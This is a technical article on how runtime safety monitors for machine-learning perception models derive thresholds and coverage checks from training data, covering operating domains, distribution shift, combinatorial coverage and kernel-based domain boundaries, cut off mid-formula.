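# Deriving runtime monitor thresholds and coverage from training data

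## What a runtime monitor takes from the training data

A runtime monitor checks a machine-learning model while the model is in use and triggers a response when a condition fails. Suppose a company builds a camera system to recognise objects on the road. The company requires every training image to have a certain minimum brightness, because nobody could make out the object in a darker image. A monitor in the finished car can reuse that minimum as its threshold. It computes the average brightness of each live image and raises an alarm if the average falls below the minimum.

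This monitor simply compares two numbers. One of them comes from a decision about data, so anyone who changes that decision also changes the correct alarm setting, even if nobody tells the people who maintain the alarm.

Engineers write the rules that ordinary software follows, and they can usually say where those rules stop applying. Most work on monitoring concerns neural networks, which have no such rules. A network's behaviour comes from many numerical weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) point out in their survey of the field, *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, that building a model this way makes its operational boundaries hard to determine. Networks tend to do well on inputs that resemble their training examples and worse as inputs become less similar. This tendency has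 exceptions in both directions, but it is why people look to the training data for a model's limits.

A runtime monitor cannot check a perception model's answers directly, because nobody has the right answer at the moment of use. If a car already had the pedestrians' positions from another source, it would not need the model. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, conclude that monitors for perception have to detect errors indirectly. The model's own confidence is not a safe guide to whether its answer is right. Cheng and colleagues ran 10,000 pictures of clothing through a network trained only to read handwritten digits, and for about 4,000 of them the network output some digit with a probability of 0.95 or more.

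Ordinary cars already carry monitors. Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone, has a "degradation detection system" meant to recognise when the cameras cannot see well enough and warn the driver. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), a summary by the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, covers nine incidents, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system either did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, such as glare and airborne obscurants, or alerted the driver only immediately before the impact. The investigation is still open.

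### What a monitor's specification has to fix

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a July letter to Tesla, amounts to a request for that monitor's specification. NHTSA asks which visibility conditions the system recognises and how, how severe they must be before it hands control back, how much time passes between detection, alert and disengagement, and what braking or steering accompanies these steps. It also asks which conditions the system cannot recognise, which is probably the hardest item to answer.

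For a monitor that rests on training data, the specification comes down to five items.

| Item | In the brightness example | Dependence on the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity observed | Average brightness of each live image | None for a plain image property; strong for a value inside the model, since training gave that value its meaning |
| Reference set (the data from which the monitor learns what counts as normal) | The training images | Complete, since it is usually the training set itself |
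| Score | The brightness value | Slight here; strong where the score measures how unlike the reference set an input is |
| Threshold | The minimum in the data requirement | Strong, though someone still has to choose how strict to be |
| Response | An alarm | None directly |

According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recognises three places where a monitor can observe a quantity: the input, the output and the model's internal representation of the situation. An input monitor is practical because a team can build it without touching the model. Ferreira and colleagues see this independence as a drawback, because two networks with the same training data can learn different features, and a monitor that does not observe the model's internals will miss the difference.

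A runtime monitor's dependence on the training data is plainest in its reference set. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual approach. Developers have no examples of unsafe inputs when they build the monitor, so they fit it to the model's training set and have it reject inputs that look too different from it.

A monitor's thresholds come only partly from the training data. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of brightness limit for a drone that looks for people on a landing site. One is a fixed limit that excludes very dark images regardless of the training data, and the other is derived from the distribution of brightness over the training images. For the second kind, someone still has to decide how much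 of the distribution to exclude. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) gives 1 per cent as an example of how much of the extremes to cut off. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) used a different score and deliberately set a threshold that rejected 30 per cent of the training images.

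The response to an alarm depends on the surrounding system. Ferreira and colleagues list switching to a simpler controller, handing over to a human and emergency braking. They note that a handover is hazardous when the situation calls for a fast reaction, and that braking may be unsafe on a highway. The time taken to raise the alarm also matters. If a camera delivers ten images a second and the monitor needs five to raise an alarm, a car moving at 20 metres a second travels 10 metres before the alarm goes off. The training data do not determine the response, but the response affects how early the alarm should go off and how often it can acceptably do so.

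### The conditions a model can handle

That phrase covers three different ideas, and a good deal of confusion about monitors comes from running them together.

The operational design domain is the stated conditions under which a system or model should work. EASA's definition, which Torens and colleagues quote, mentions "environmental, geographical, and/or time-of-day restrictions". In principle, engineers write these conditions down first and then collect data to match, but they don't always follow that order. Torens and colleagues set their own limits from the available training data and engineering judgment. Cheng and colleagues remark that for complex autonomous systems, the written domain is often incomplete and the domain is only implicit in the data the developers collected.

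The training distribution is the probability distribution from which developers assume the training examples came. An input from anywhere else is out-of-distribution. The training distribution has no sharp boundary because people only ever see a sample from it. Guérin and colleagues illustrate this with an image classifier that was right on 94 per cent of its test images. When they brightened the images in steps, accuracy fell to 80 per cent, then 55, then 38. They found no clear step at which the images left the training distribution, and it is hard to see how anyone could find one without a further criterion, such as a minimum acceptable accuracy.

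The model scope is the set of inputs on which a particular model is correct. Guérin and colleagues give it a formal definition. If f(x) is the model's output for an input x, and Ω(x) is the right answer, the scope is the set of all x for which f(x) = Ω(x). The scope belongs to one model only. A second network with different weights will have a different scope, even if both learned from the same images. Where answers are not simply right or wrong, the scope also needs a tolerance. Dario and colleagues, whose model draws a box around the runway in an image from a landing aircraft, accept a box only if the area it shares with the true box is at least 0.7 of the area the two cover together. (The term has a rival use. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, "out-of-model-scope" describes an input that fails to activate the internal features on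 which the model relies, and a model could still be right about such an input by luck.)

Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, use a traffic-sign detector for the European market to show how the operational design domain, the training distribution and the model scope can differ. A Chinese sign is outside the operational design domain. A rare European sign is inside it, but if only a few training images contain the sign, the model may not learn it, and for practical purposes the sign is outside the training distribution. The worrying case is a sign that is in the training images but that the model still gets wrong because of how the developers tuned the training. That sign is inside the operational design domain and the training distribution but outside the model scope, and comparing it with the training images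 will not reveal the problem.

Training data can also include cases outside the operational design domain. For runway approaches, the domain that Dario and colleagues adopted requires the aircraft to be within a cone of positions and angles. They checked a public training set of 12,212 synthetic images against the cone and found that only 64 per cent lay inside it. They removed the other 4,344. A monitor fitted to the full set would have treated approaches outside the domain as normal.

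An input can also be unfamiliar but harmless. Dario and colleagues slightly blurred their test images and considered the results out-of-distribution. The detector still handled about 75 per cent of the blurred images without error, compared with 80 per cent of the originals. A monitor that rejected every blurred image would have discarded about three correct outputs for each error it stopped.

Of the three, only the model scope matters for safety, but a monitor cannot observe it. Developers can test the model on examples for which they have the right answers. For other inputs, the monitor has to estimate the scope from something it can measure, most obviously the stated conditions and the training examples.

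### Changed appearance and changed content

Inputs can depart from the training data in two ways, which call for different monitors. One is covariate shift, a change in the appearance of the inputs. The probability p(x) of meeting a given input changes, but p(y|x), the probability of a label y given that input, does not. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night, when pedestrians look different but their label is the same. They list causes such as a blurring camera, more rain or fog than the designers expected, and a car built for US roads being imported to the UK. Biased collection can have the same effect, if the developers gathered too few images of some condition because it was expensive or dangerous to record.

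Semantic shift is a change in content, though definitions vary in breadth. Ferreira and colleagues use the term only for familiar kinds of object in unfamiliar form, such as an overturned truck, or people in winter clothes when the detector was trained only on summer images. They use "novelty" for wholly new kinds of object, such as a dog crossing the road in front of a model that has no category for dogs. Dario and colleagues count both as semantic shift. The broader definition is more convenient for monitoring because in both cases the problem is the image's content rather than its quality.

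The brightness monitor will detect nightfall but not a new kind of road sign in good daylight, because the image's brightness is normal. Noise-removal software or a backup sensor may compensate for a degraded image, but neither helps with a kind of object that was absent from the training data. The model cannot be right about any input from a new category, so all such inputs are outside the model scope.

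Hodge and colleagues define semantic shift by its labels, and their definition also includes concept shift, where p(x) stays the same but p(y|x) changes. For example, if a road authority gives an existing sign a new meaning, the images look the same but the model's answers are now wrong. A monitor that compares images with the training set cannot detect this change.

### Counting what a monitor gains and costs

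A monitor can fail by letting errors through or by rejecting good outputs, and an evaluation has to count both. Guerin and colleagues proposed three measures for the purpose. In their general form, these compare the safety of the whole system with and without the monitor, and the progress it makes on its task. Dario and colleagues reduce them to shares of all images, which anyone with a labelled test set can compute:

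- Safety gain is the share of all inputs on which the model is wrong and the monitor rejects the output.
- Residual hazard is the share on which the model is wrong and the monitor accepts the output.
- Availability cost is the share on which the model is right and the monitor rejects the output anyway.

Take an invented batch of 1,000 images, on which a model makes 80 errors.

| | Monitor rejects | Monitor accepts | Total |
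|---|---|---|---|
| Model wrong | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Model right | 46 | 874 | 920 |

The safety gain is 5 per cent (50/1,000), the residual hazard is 3 per cent (30/1,000), and the availability cost is 4.6 per cent (46/1,000). Safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the model's error rate, here 8 per cent, so the same monitor will show a smaller safety gain on a better model without having become any worse. Developers often work to a false-alarm budget, the largest share of normal inputs that a monitor may reject. If "normal" means the 920 images that the model gets right, this monitor's false-alarm rate is 46/920, or 5 per cent, which is higher than the availability cost because that is a share of all 1,000 images.

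None of these figures is enough on its own to judge a monitor. A monitor that rejected everything would have a safety gain of 8 per cent and a residual hazard of zero, but an availability cost of 92 per cent.

Counting images also treats every error as equally serious, which is wrong for most systems. Guerin and colleagues point out that reading a 30 speed limit as a 20 is much less serious than reading a stop sign as a 30 limit. The harm from a false alarm similarly depends on how the system responds. In a simulated street, Guerin and colleagues tested a monitor that stopped the car whenever image contrast fell below a threshold or the detected objects jumped about implausibly. Measured frame by frame, the monitor reduced availability by 6.5 per cent, but because any alarm ended the drive, the car lost 80 per cent of its running time.

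## Limits and coverage for named operating conditions

The simplest monitors check named conditions that sensors can measure, such as height, speed or brightness. Anyone can read a limit like "20 to 50 metres", compare it with the data and dispute it. The German Aerospace Center built a monitor of this kind for an air taxi, and Torens and colleagues tested it on a drone. A camera under the drone checks the landing pad for people, and the aircraft must not land if anyone is there.

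### From operating domain to runtime limit

The aircraft and its person detector have different domains. EASA calls the aircraft's operating conditions the "operational domain" and reserves "operational design domain" for those of the machine-learning component, here the person detector.

| Condition | Aircraft | Person detector |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 0 to 100 m | 20 to 50 m |
| Speed | 0 to 15 m/s | 0 to 10 m/s |
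| Camera angle | −45° to +45° | −10° to +10° |
| Place | One airfield | Four overlapping zones on the airfield |

The aircraft may fly at 80 metres, but nobody should rely on the detector there. The gap at the bottom of the range is a bigger problem, because an air taxi must pass through the last 20 metres to land and the detector is outside its domain there. The check for people must therefore finish above 20 metres, or something else must take over.

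Each condition is limited because it affects the images. Height determines how many pixels a person fills, speed can blur the picture, and tilt changes the angle from which the camera shows a person. The zones keep trees, streets and houses out of view so that the background stays plain. Each limit therefore applies to the training data as well as the flight. For a height range of 20 to 50 metres, the team must collect images from those heights, and the monitor then compares the live height with the same two numbers.

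In practice, the limits have to be converted before a monitor can use them. *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems*, by Torens, Gupta and colleagues, describes software that automates part of the step from limits to monitor for the same drone. The software exports each condition with its limits, plus optional warning limits slightly inside them (25 and 45 metres for height), and turns these into alarm rules. But the drone's flight software logs height in millimetres above sea level, while the limits are in metres above the ground. The height rules in the paper's example fire below 200 and above 230, which are evidently the limits of 20 and 50 metres plus 180 metres for the airfield's elevation. Someone also had to match each condition to a logged quantity by hand. In the flight tests, the monitor calculated height above ground by subtracting the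 elevation on a terrain map from the satellite-positioning height, so the height check also depended on the map.

It is easiest to match training data to operating limits when the limits are set first. Torens, Gupta and colleagues also describe a system for detecting other aircraft, which they trained entirely on images from a flight simulator. They fixed the domain at 10,000 to 15,000 feet and 300 to 430 miles per hour, sampled conditions from within it, and rendered a training image for each sample. A team working with a real drone cannot generate images this way and has to check afterwards which conditions its images cover.

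Height and speed describe the flight, but the detector receives only pixels. Dario and colleagues note that limits on the whole system do not always correspond to limits on the data, and that people often use machine learning because nobody can fully specify the domain. They describe a method from earlier work by Cappi and colleagues on runway detection, in which engineers project the aircraft's permitted positions into the image to get limits on how the runway appears. This works because geometry determines how a runway looks from a given position. Haze, glare and a dirty lens cannot be derived from the aircraft's position, so the monitor has to measure the image to check for them.

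### Limits learned from the training images

Torens and colleagues interviewed experts on perception and settled on four image properties. Each comes out as a number between 0 and 1.

- Brightness: convert the image to greyscale, take the mean of all pixel values and divide by 255, the highest possible value.
- Saturation: convert the image to a colour format that has a separate saturation channel, take the mean of that channel and divide by 255. A low value can point to haze.
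- Entropy: a stand-in for contrast, which has no standard measure. If p(i) is the share of pixels with grey value i, the entropy is H = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i), summed over the 256 grey values. Dividing by 8, the maximum, brings it into the range 0 to 1.
- Edges: apply a Laplace filter, which brings out abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, and take the share of pixels whose filtered value is at least 25.

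Each property can have a fixed limit or one learned from the training images. Finding a learned limit takes four steps:

1. Compute the property for every training image.
2. Fit a beta distribution to the values. This is a family of curves on the range 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two parameters, a and b.
3. Choose the quantiles beyond which the training images are too few to justify trust in the detector, and read off the corresponding values.
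4. Compute the property for each live image and raise an alarm if it falls outside those values.

Suppose the brightness of the training images has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The beta distribution with that mean and standard deviation has a = b = 12. If the team cuts off 0.5 per cent of the distribution at each end, the limits are about 0.25 and 0.75. Torens and colleagues give no cut-off values.

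Fitting a curve gives steadier limits than ranking the images. The darkest half per cent of 1,000 images is only five images, so a limit based on them will vary a lot from one sample to the next. But fitting requires an assumption about the distribution's shape, and a beta distribution of this kind has a single hump. If half the training images come from bright noon flights and half from dusk, the real distribution has two humps with a gap between them, and the fitted curve will treat the gap as normal. The air taxi's training data may have this problem, since the team combined a public set of search-and-rescue photographs with images from its own earlier flights.

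### What the flight tests found

Torens and colleagues flew the drone twelve times in October 2022, with mannequins in place of people. On several flights they deliberately went outside the detector's limits by flying at 10 or 80 metres, flying at 15 metres per second, or tilting the camera by 45 degrees. The flights produced 6,993 images, and the team labelled a random sample of 587 by hand.

Over all flights, the detector's precision was 0.74, meaning 74 per cent of its detections were mannequins. Its recall was 0.51, so it found about half of the mannequins in view. On the images inside the limits, precision rose to 0.96 and recall to 0.87.

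That large difference shows that the conditions matter, but it is weaker evidence for the particular limits. The high flight was at 80 metres, so the results would look much the same if the detector worked well up to 60. Torens and colleagues do not say how many correct detections the limits would have discarded, so we don't know how much the limits would reduce availability. The detector also still missed 13 per cent of the mannequins when height, speed and angle were all within limits, which is a lot for a system meant to keep aircraft from landing on people.

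For the last flight the team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens. The drone flew at 40 metres and 5 metres per second with the camera pointing straight down, so no limit on the flight conditions could have revealed the fault. Brightness, saturation and entropy were little help either, because they were much the same as on other flights. Only the fourth image property, the edge value, revealed the blur. It never rose above 0.01 with the tape on and never fell below 0.1 without it, so any limit between those two numbers would have separated the images completely. A monitor can evidently detect a fault only if it measures a property that the fault changes, so a team that had left out the edge value would have had no warning.

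### Checks generated from a training set

Experts can discuss four image properties one at a time, but a model that works on business records may take hundreds of columns. Software can propose the limits for these. *Data Validation for Machine Learning*, by Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues (2019) at Google, argues that input data should be checked and given as much care as the algorithm, because errors in the data can cancel out any gain from a better algorithm.

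The usual form is a schema, a list of what each column should contain. Amazon's open-source library Deequ can draft one. *Deequ data quality validation for machine learning pipelines* describes tools that profile a large dataset and use the results to suggest constraints. Where a fixed threshold is hard to choose, for instance because a figure varies with the season, the user can plug in an algorithm that derives the threshold from past values.

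Amazon also sells a monitoring service that uses the library. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues, 2021) lists the service's built-in checks.

| Check | Taken from the training set | What would raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Whether a column holds numbers or text | Income arrives as text |
| Columns | Which columns exist | A column is missing, or there is an extra one |
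| Completeness | How often a column has a value | Applicants leave their age blank |
| Categories | Which values occur | An employment status that no training record has |
| Drift | How often each value occurs | The mix of applicants changes |

Nigenda and colleagues report the blank ages as a real case. A lender's training records always included the applicant's age, but the lender later made the question optional, and the completeness check alerted the people who maintained the model. A range limit on a number works like the brightness limit, and it helps detect another fault that Nigenda and colleagues mention, an upstream change of units from feet to inches.

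The drift check needs a measure of distance between two distributions. One that the service uses is the largest gap between any two corresponding bars of their histograms:

distance = max over x of |p(x) − q(x)|

Here p(x) is the share of training records with the value x, and q(x) is the share of live records with that value. For example, if 50 per cent of applicants in the training set rent their home, 30 per cent have a mortgage and 20 per cent own it outright, while the live figures are 38, 41 and 21, the gaps are 12, 11 and 1 points and the distance is 0.12. With a tolerance of 0.10, the check would raise an alarm, provided there are enough live records. A distance of 0.12 could easily be chance among 100 applicants, but not among 10,000. The service therefore estimates how likely it is that the live data came from a distribution within the tolerance.

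Drift is a property of many inputs together, so this monitor is a different kind from the one on the drone. The Amazon service analyses records in hourly batches, so the lender may already have acted on an hour of decisions by the time the service raises an alarm. Type, completeness and category checks can in principle avoid this delay, because a single record can fail them.

These checks catch a lot of broken data, but a record can pass all of them and still be wrong. Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) call schema validation necessary but not sufficient, and report many cases of corrupted data in their own systems despite using it. These checks also miss concept shift. In another example from Nigenda and colleagues, mortgage interest rates fell, so the same income could support a larger loan, and a model trained on years of higher rates rejected too many applicants. The service detected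 this only by comparing the model's predictions with the true outcomes.

### Combinations of conditions

Nearly all of the limits so far apply to one quantity at a time, so the monitor accepts any combination of values within them, including combinations of extremes. The air-taxi detector may operate at speeds up to 10 metres per second and heights down to 20 metres. At the same speed, the ground crosses the image two and a half times as fast from 20 metres as from 50 metres, so flying at both the maximum speed and the minimum height produces the most motion blur that the limits allow. The separate limits don't guarantee that any training image was taken under those combined conditions.

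Accidents can come from combinations of conditions that are each common on their own. Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues (2024), in *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, give the example of a car's camera that failed to recognise a white truck against a bright sky. White trucks and bright skies are both common, so a separate limit on either could exclude the combination only by also excluding a great deal of normal driving. Under EASA's definition of the operational design domain, the permitted range of one condition may depend on the value of another, but it is difficult to find out which combinations need such a rule.

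The obvious way to check coverage is with a grid that divides each condition into a few values or bands and has a cell for every full combination. A cell counts as uncovered if it contains fewer than some minimum number of training images. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), a German research institute's catalogue for assessors, includes a coverage check of this type.

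The grid soon becomes too large as conditions are added. Five conditions with four values each give 4⁵ = 1,024 cells. With a minimum of 30 images per cell, the team needs at least 30,720 images, even if they are spread perfectly evenly. A sixth condition with four values would quadruple that number.

Combinatorial coverage avoids this growth by counting small combinations instead of whole cells. The idea comes from software testing. Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker (2021), in *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement*, a draft paper from the US standards institute NIST, cite studies in which one or two inputs were enough to cause most software failures, with progressively fewer failures involving three or more. If there are n conditions with v values each, the number of combinations of t conditions with particular values is

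C(n, t) × vᵗ

where C(n, t) is the number of ways to choose t conditions out of n. For pairs, t is 2. Five conditions give 10 ways to choose two of them, and each choice has 4 × 4 = 16 possible settings, so there are 160 pairs instead of 1,024 cells. Coverage is the share of these pairs that occurs somewhere in the data. In the version that Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) use in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, only valid pairs count, so nobody has to find a photograph of deep snow on a hot day.

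In a small example from Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker, four yes-or-no conditions, a, b, c and d, give 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of values, and the sample data contain 19 of them, or 79 per cent. The missing five include both pairs in which b and c differ, so b and c always have the same value in the sample, and a model trained on the data could not learn which of the two matters.

Lanus, Lee and Freeman (2024) recount in a talk a well-known example of the same problem in image recognition. A classifier meant to distinguish huskies from wolves had learned to detect snow instead, because the training images had too few huskies in snow and too few wolves in towns. Counting huskies, wolves and snowy scenes separately would not have exposed the problem.

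### From an uncovered pair to an alarm

In a hypothetical example, the air-taxi team records five conditions for every training image, including the landing site's surface and the light. The invented counts below cover only that pair.

| | Overcast | High sun | Low sun | Dusk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 900 | 1,400 | 350 | 120 |
| Grass | 700 | 1,100 | 260 | 90 |
| Gravel | 240 | 310 | 75 | 40 |
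| Snow | 180 | 60 | 0 | 8 |

Snow appears in 248 images and low sun in 685, so both pass a check on single conditions, but no image shows them together. If the team requires at least 30 images for each pair, snow in low sun and snow at dusk are both uncovered, so the monitor gets a rule that raises an alarm when the surface is snow and the light is low sun or dusk.

The complete monitor is a table of 160 counts. For each live image, it determines the five conditions, looks up the ten pairs they form, and raises an alarm if any count is below the minimum. The lookup takes almost no computation. The alarm includes an explanation that a pilot can understand, and it identifies the images the team should collect next. Lanus, Lee and Freeman similarly propose that the system alert a human when it operates in a gap in the model's data, and that the developers gather or synthesise data to fill the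 gap.

A weakness of pair coverage is that a few images can produce a high score. Each image contains ten pairs, so 16 images chosen to avoid repeating any pair would cover all 160. Coverage would then be 100 per cent, even though 1,008 of the 1,024 cells were empty. Requiring 30 images per pair raises the minimum to 480 images, but those cells can still be empty. A combination of three conditions can be absent from the data even though each of its pairs is common, and a monitor that counts pairs will accept it. Counting triples would catch it, but would require a table with 640 entries and more data.

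Coverage also depends on the width of the bands. If the height band runs from 20 to 30 metres and all its images come from 21 metres, the band counts as covered. Narrower bands would show the gap, but they bring back the large number of combinations that checking pairs was supposed to avoid. Methods that fit a region around the data points themselves don't need bands.

### How well coverage predicts errors

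The same counts can compare two datasets. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues defined set difference combinatorial coverage for this purpose in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*. It is the fraction of distinct pairs in the new data that are missing from the training data. A value of 0 means that the training data contain every pair in the new data, and 1 means that they contain none.

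Lanus, Lee and Freeman describe a test on overhead images from California. A model trained on southern images did worse in the north, but one trained on northern images did not do worse in the south. This matched the difference in coverage, as the northern images contained 98 per cent of the southern combinations, while the southern images contained only 88 per cent of the northern ones. The agreement is encouraging, but with only two regions it could be luck.

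In a more detailed test with handwritten digits, Cody and colleagues trained a network on 9,000 of 10,000 upright images, then tested it on all 10,000 after rotating them by 15 to 90 degrees. They recorded four conditions for each image: the digit, whether it contains a closed loop, how dense the ink is, and a region number from an autoencoder, a network that compresses images into a few numbers. An image counted as uncovered if any of its six pairs of condition values was absent from the upright images. At 45 degrees, the network was right on 49 per cent of the covered images and 18 per cent of the uncovered ones.

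Coverage clearly carries information about errors. Whether it makes a good alarm is a different question. If a monitor had rejected every uncovered image, the figures that Cody and colleagues report would give roughly these results, as shares of all images at each angle:

| Rotation | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.3% |
| 45° | 13.8% | 42.4% | 3.0% |
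| 90° | 28.7% | 54.1% | 2.8% |

At 15 degrees, the monitor would have rejected about four correct answers for each error it stopped. At the larger angles, its alarms were mostly justified, but it would have missed most errors. In a slide, NIST (2024) assumes that the "model works" for combinations present in both training and testing. That is too generous on these figures, because the network was wrong on about half of the covered images at 45 degrees and nearly four in five at 90 degrees.

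A real monitor could not have reached these numbers, because two of the four conditions, the digit and whether it has a closed loop, come from the correct label, which is not available at runtime. Using the model's own output instead can make the monitor miss the errors it is meant to catch. For example, if the classifier labels a husky in snow as a wolf, the monitor looks up "wolf, snow", finds plenty of training images and raises no alarm.

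The overall coverage figure cannot replace the check on each image. As the rotation grew from 15 to 90 degrees, accuracy fell from 95 to 17 per cent, but the share of pairs in the rotated images that were missing from the upright ones only fluctuated between 5 and 10 per cent. The reverse share, of upright pairs missing from the rotated images, did rise steadily. However, a monitor could compute it only for a large batch, and in ordinary use it would also rise whenever the live data were merely less varied than the training data.

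### Conditions that nobody recorded or named

To establish coverage of a condition, it must be possible to identify that condition in both the training records and live operation. Torens, Gupta and colleagues observe that a team can write "cobblestones" into an operating domain, but a sensor may be unable to distinguish them from concrete. They raise the same doubt about cloudiness and "urban environment". Some such concepts can be defined by measurements. For example, one proposal they cite defines light rain by limits on droplet size and rainfall rate. They conclude that the machine-learning component cannot be used safely if no sensor can determine a condition or if the sensor fails. This is strict, but it follows from having a stated domain. The training records can also lack the necessary information. A drone always has its height available, but if a public image set does not record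 the height of each photograph, nobody can count how many were taken from 30 metres.

Recording every condition would also cause problems, because each one adds pairs and therefore more rules and alarms. Some conditions make no difference to the model. Lanus, Lee and Freeman looked for the ones that do by leaving particular values of a condition out of a training set of overhead aircraft images and measuring the effect on performance. Landscape type, hour of the day and image resolution had statistically significant effects on a combined score of precision and recall (p-values of 0.0002, 0.0012 and 0.02). Season was borderline at 0.06, and they found no detectable effect for the camera's viewing angle. Such an experiment takes substantial resources, but it replaces guesswork about which conditions need a limit. It can only test conditions that were recorded.

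Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, see a more basic problem. People describe a domain in terms of road layouts, weather and other road users, but a neural network works on arrays of numbers, and its actual domain may not match those categories. Fog and rain are hard for human drivers, but they may not be the conditions in which a given network performs badly. Their example is a piece of street art on a building that a widely used object detector labelled as a bus. No ordinary list of operating conditions would have excluded that wall. They argue that tightening the description and collecting more data to match will "plug a few more holes" at best, and may create false confidence.

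The digit experiment supports them. Cody and colleagues report that without the autoencoder's region number, coverage did not correlate with error. Loop and ink density barely change when an image is rotated, so the conditions with recognisable names could not detect the rotation. The named conditions were still useful. When Cody and colleagues relied mainly on region, and treated every image in a region as uncovered if any image there was, the difference in accuracy shrank, and at 75 and 90 degrees it reversed.

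In the air-taxi flights, by contrast, limits that engineers had chosen largely by judgment raised recall from 0.51 to 0.87. Height and camera angle change the size and shape of a person in the image, so they probably affect a detector's performance. Named conditions seem to work when there is a physical reason for the image to change in a way that matters, and to fail when the model depends on something nobody thought to describe. They are worth having for the obvious hazards, but meeting all of them does not show that an input is safe.

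Ryan and McDermid would still start from a human description when designing the model. They would then probe the trained model to find where it actually works, and base the monitor on the result. They say they do not know how feasible this is. Someone would have to translate the findings back into terms that a sensor can check and a safety engineer can use, and repeat the work whenever retraining changed the model's domain.

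## Drawing a boundary around the training examples

A monitor can measure how far a live input is from the training examples instead of counting examples in bands. The team still records height, speed and other parameters, but it treats each example as a point in a space with one axis per parameter. The monitor places the live input in the same space and checks whether enough training points are nearby.

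### Counting neighbours

The simplest rule accepts an input if at least k training examples lie within a distance r of it. Suppose the drone team rescales height (20 to 50 metres) and speed (0 to 10 metres per second) so that each runs from 0 to 1, and sets r to 0.1. If every training image comes from 21 metres, a live input at 28 metres has no neighbours within r, because the difference in height alone is 7/30, or about 0.23, so the monitor raises an alarm.

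The rule grew out of work on databases. *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (2018) groups continuous values into bands, then defines the coverage of a combination of categories as the number of records that match it. *Reliability Evaluation of Individual Predictions* (2022) applies a version without bands, with k = 50 and r = 0.08, and criticises its abrupt cutoff. An input passes with 50 neighbours but fails with 49, and a small change in r can reverse either result. The paper also criticises the rule for overlooking inputs close to the boundary between two classes, where training examples may be plentiful but the model's answers are still unreliable.

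The rule also needs far more data as the number of parameters grows. In a unit square, a circle of radius 0.08 covers about 2 per cent of the area, so about 2,500 evenly spread examples are enough to give most points 50 neighbours. With five parameters, a ball of the same radius fills less than 0.002 per cent of the space, so about 2.9 million examples are needed. A larger radius would require fewer examples, but it would count examples less similar to the input as neighbours.

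Any rule based on distance also depends on how the team scales the parameters. In the drone example, a difference of 3 metres in height counts as much as a difference of 1 metre per second in speed. The team chose that scaling, and the detector may be much more sensitive to one of these differences than to the other.

### Why a convex hull encloses empty regions

A convex hull is the smallest region that contains all the training points and has no dents or holes, like the area inside a rubber band stretched around pins on a board. It needs neither k nor r. For a single parameter, it is the range from the lowest value to the highest. For two or more, it improves on separate limits because it can exclude combinations of extreme values. If all the low flights in the training data were slow, the hull leaves out the corner where the drone is both low and fast.

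The hull also contains the straight line between any two training points, so it can include conditions far from any training example. Suppose the team flew one set of flights at 25 metres and 2 metres per second, and another at 45 metres and 9 metres per second. The hull then includes 35 metres at 5.5 metres per second, although no image was taken near those conditions.

Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, tested hulls on invented domains with known boundaries. One domain was two separate discs. By geometry, a hull around both discs has twice their combined area, so half of it is empty. The measured overlap between hull and domain (their shared area divided by the total area they cover together) was therefore close to half, at 0.49. On a banana-shaped domain, the overlap was 0.34.

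A high overlap score can also hide the problem. For a ring with a small hole in the middle, the hull scored 0.90, slightly better than the kernel method that Christensen and colleagues propose, because the hole is only a sixteenth of the hull's area. But the hull's mistakes were deeper inside the forbidden area, on average 0.36 units from the true boundary, compared with 0.14 for the kernel method. If the hole represents a dangerous combination of conditions, its size is a poor measure of its importance.

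### A kernel on every example

Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center replace the hull with a small zone of influence around every example. Each zone is a kernel, a function that equals 1 at the example and falls smoothly towards 0 with distance. Their method turns recorded operating data into an operational design domain that a monitor can check live inputs against. They intend it for systems whose operating conditions are too complicated for experts to write down in full. The construction has six steps.

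1. Set aside some records as a calibration set.
2. Merge duplicates among the rest. Divide the space into cells as fine as the recording equipment's resolution, and keep one record from each occupied cell.
3. Put a kernel on each remaining example.
4. Set the kernel's width from the distances between neighbouring examples.
5. Combine the kernels into a single score, the affinity α(x), and narrow any kernels that give too high a score at points known to be outside the domain.
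6. Choose the threshold from the calibration set. An input is inside the domain if its affinity is at least the threshold.

A drone that hovers for a minute may record the same state hundreds of times. These duplicates add no new conditions, but they would raise the affinity around that state and distort the neighbour distances that determine every kernel's width. In one test, duplicates reduced the overlap with the region computed without them to 0.69, and merging them raised it to 0.94. The calibration set keeps its duplicates because it has to reflect how often each condition occurs.

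The kernel on example i has the form

αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ Σₖ (xₖ − xᵢₖ)² / vᵢₖ)

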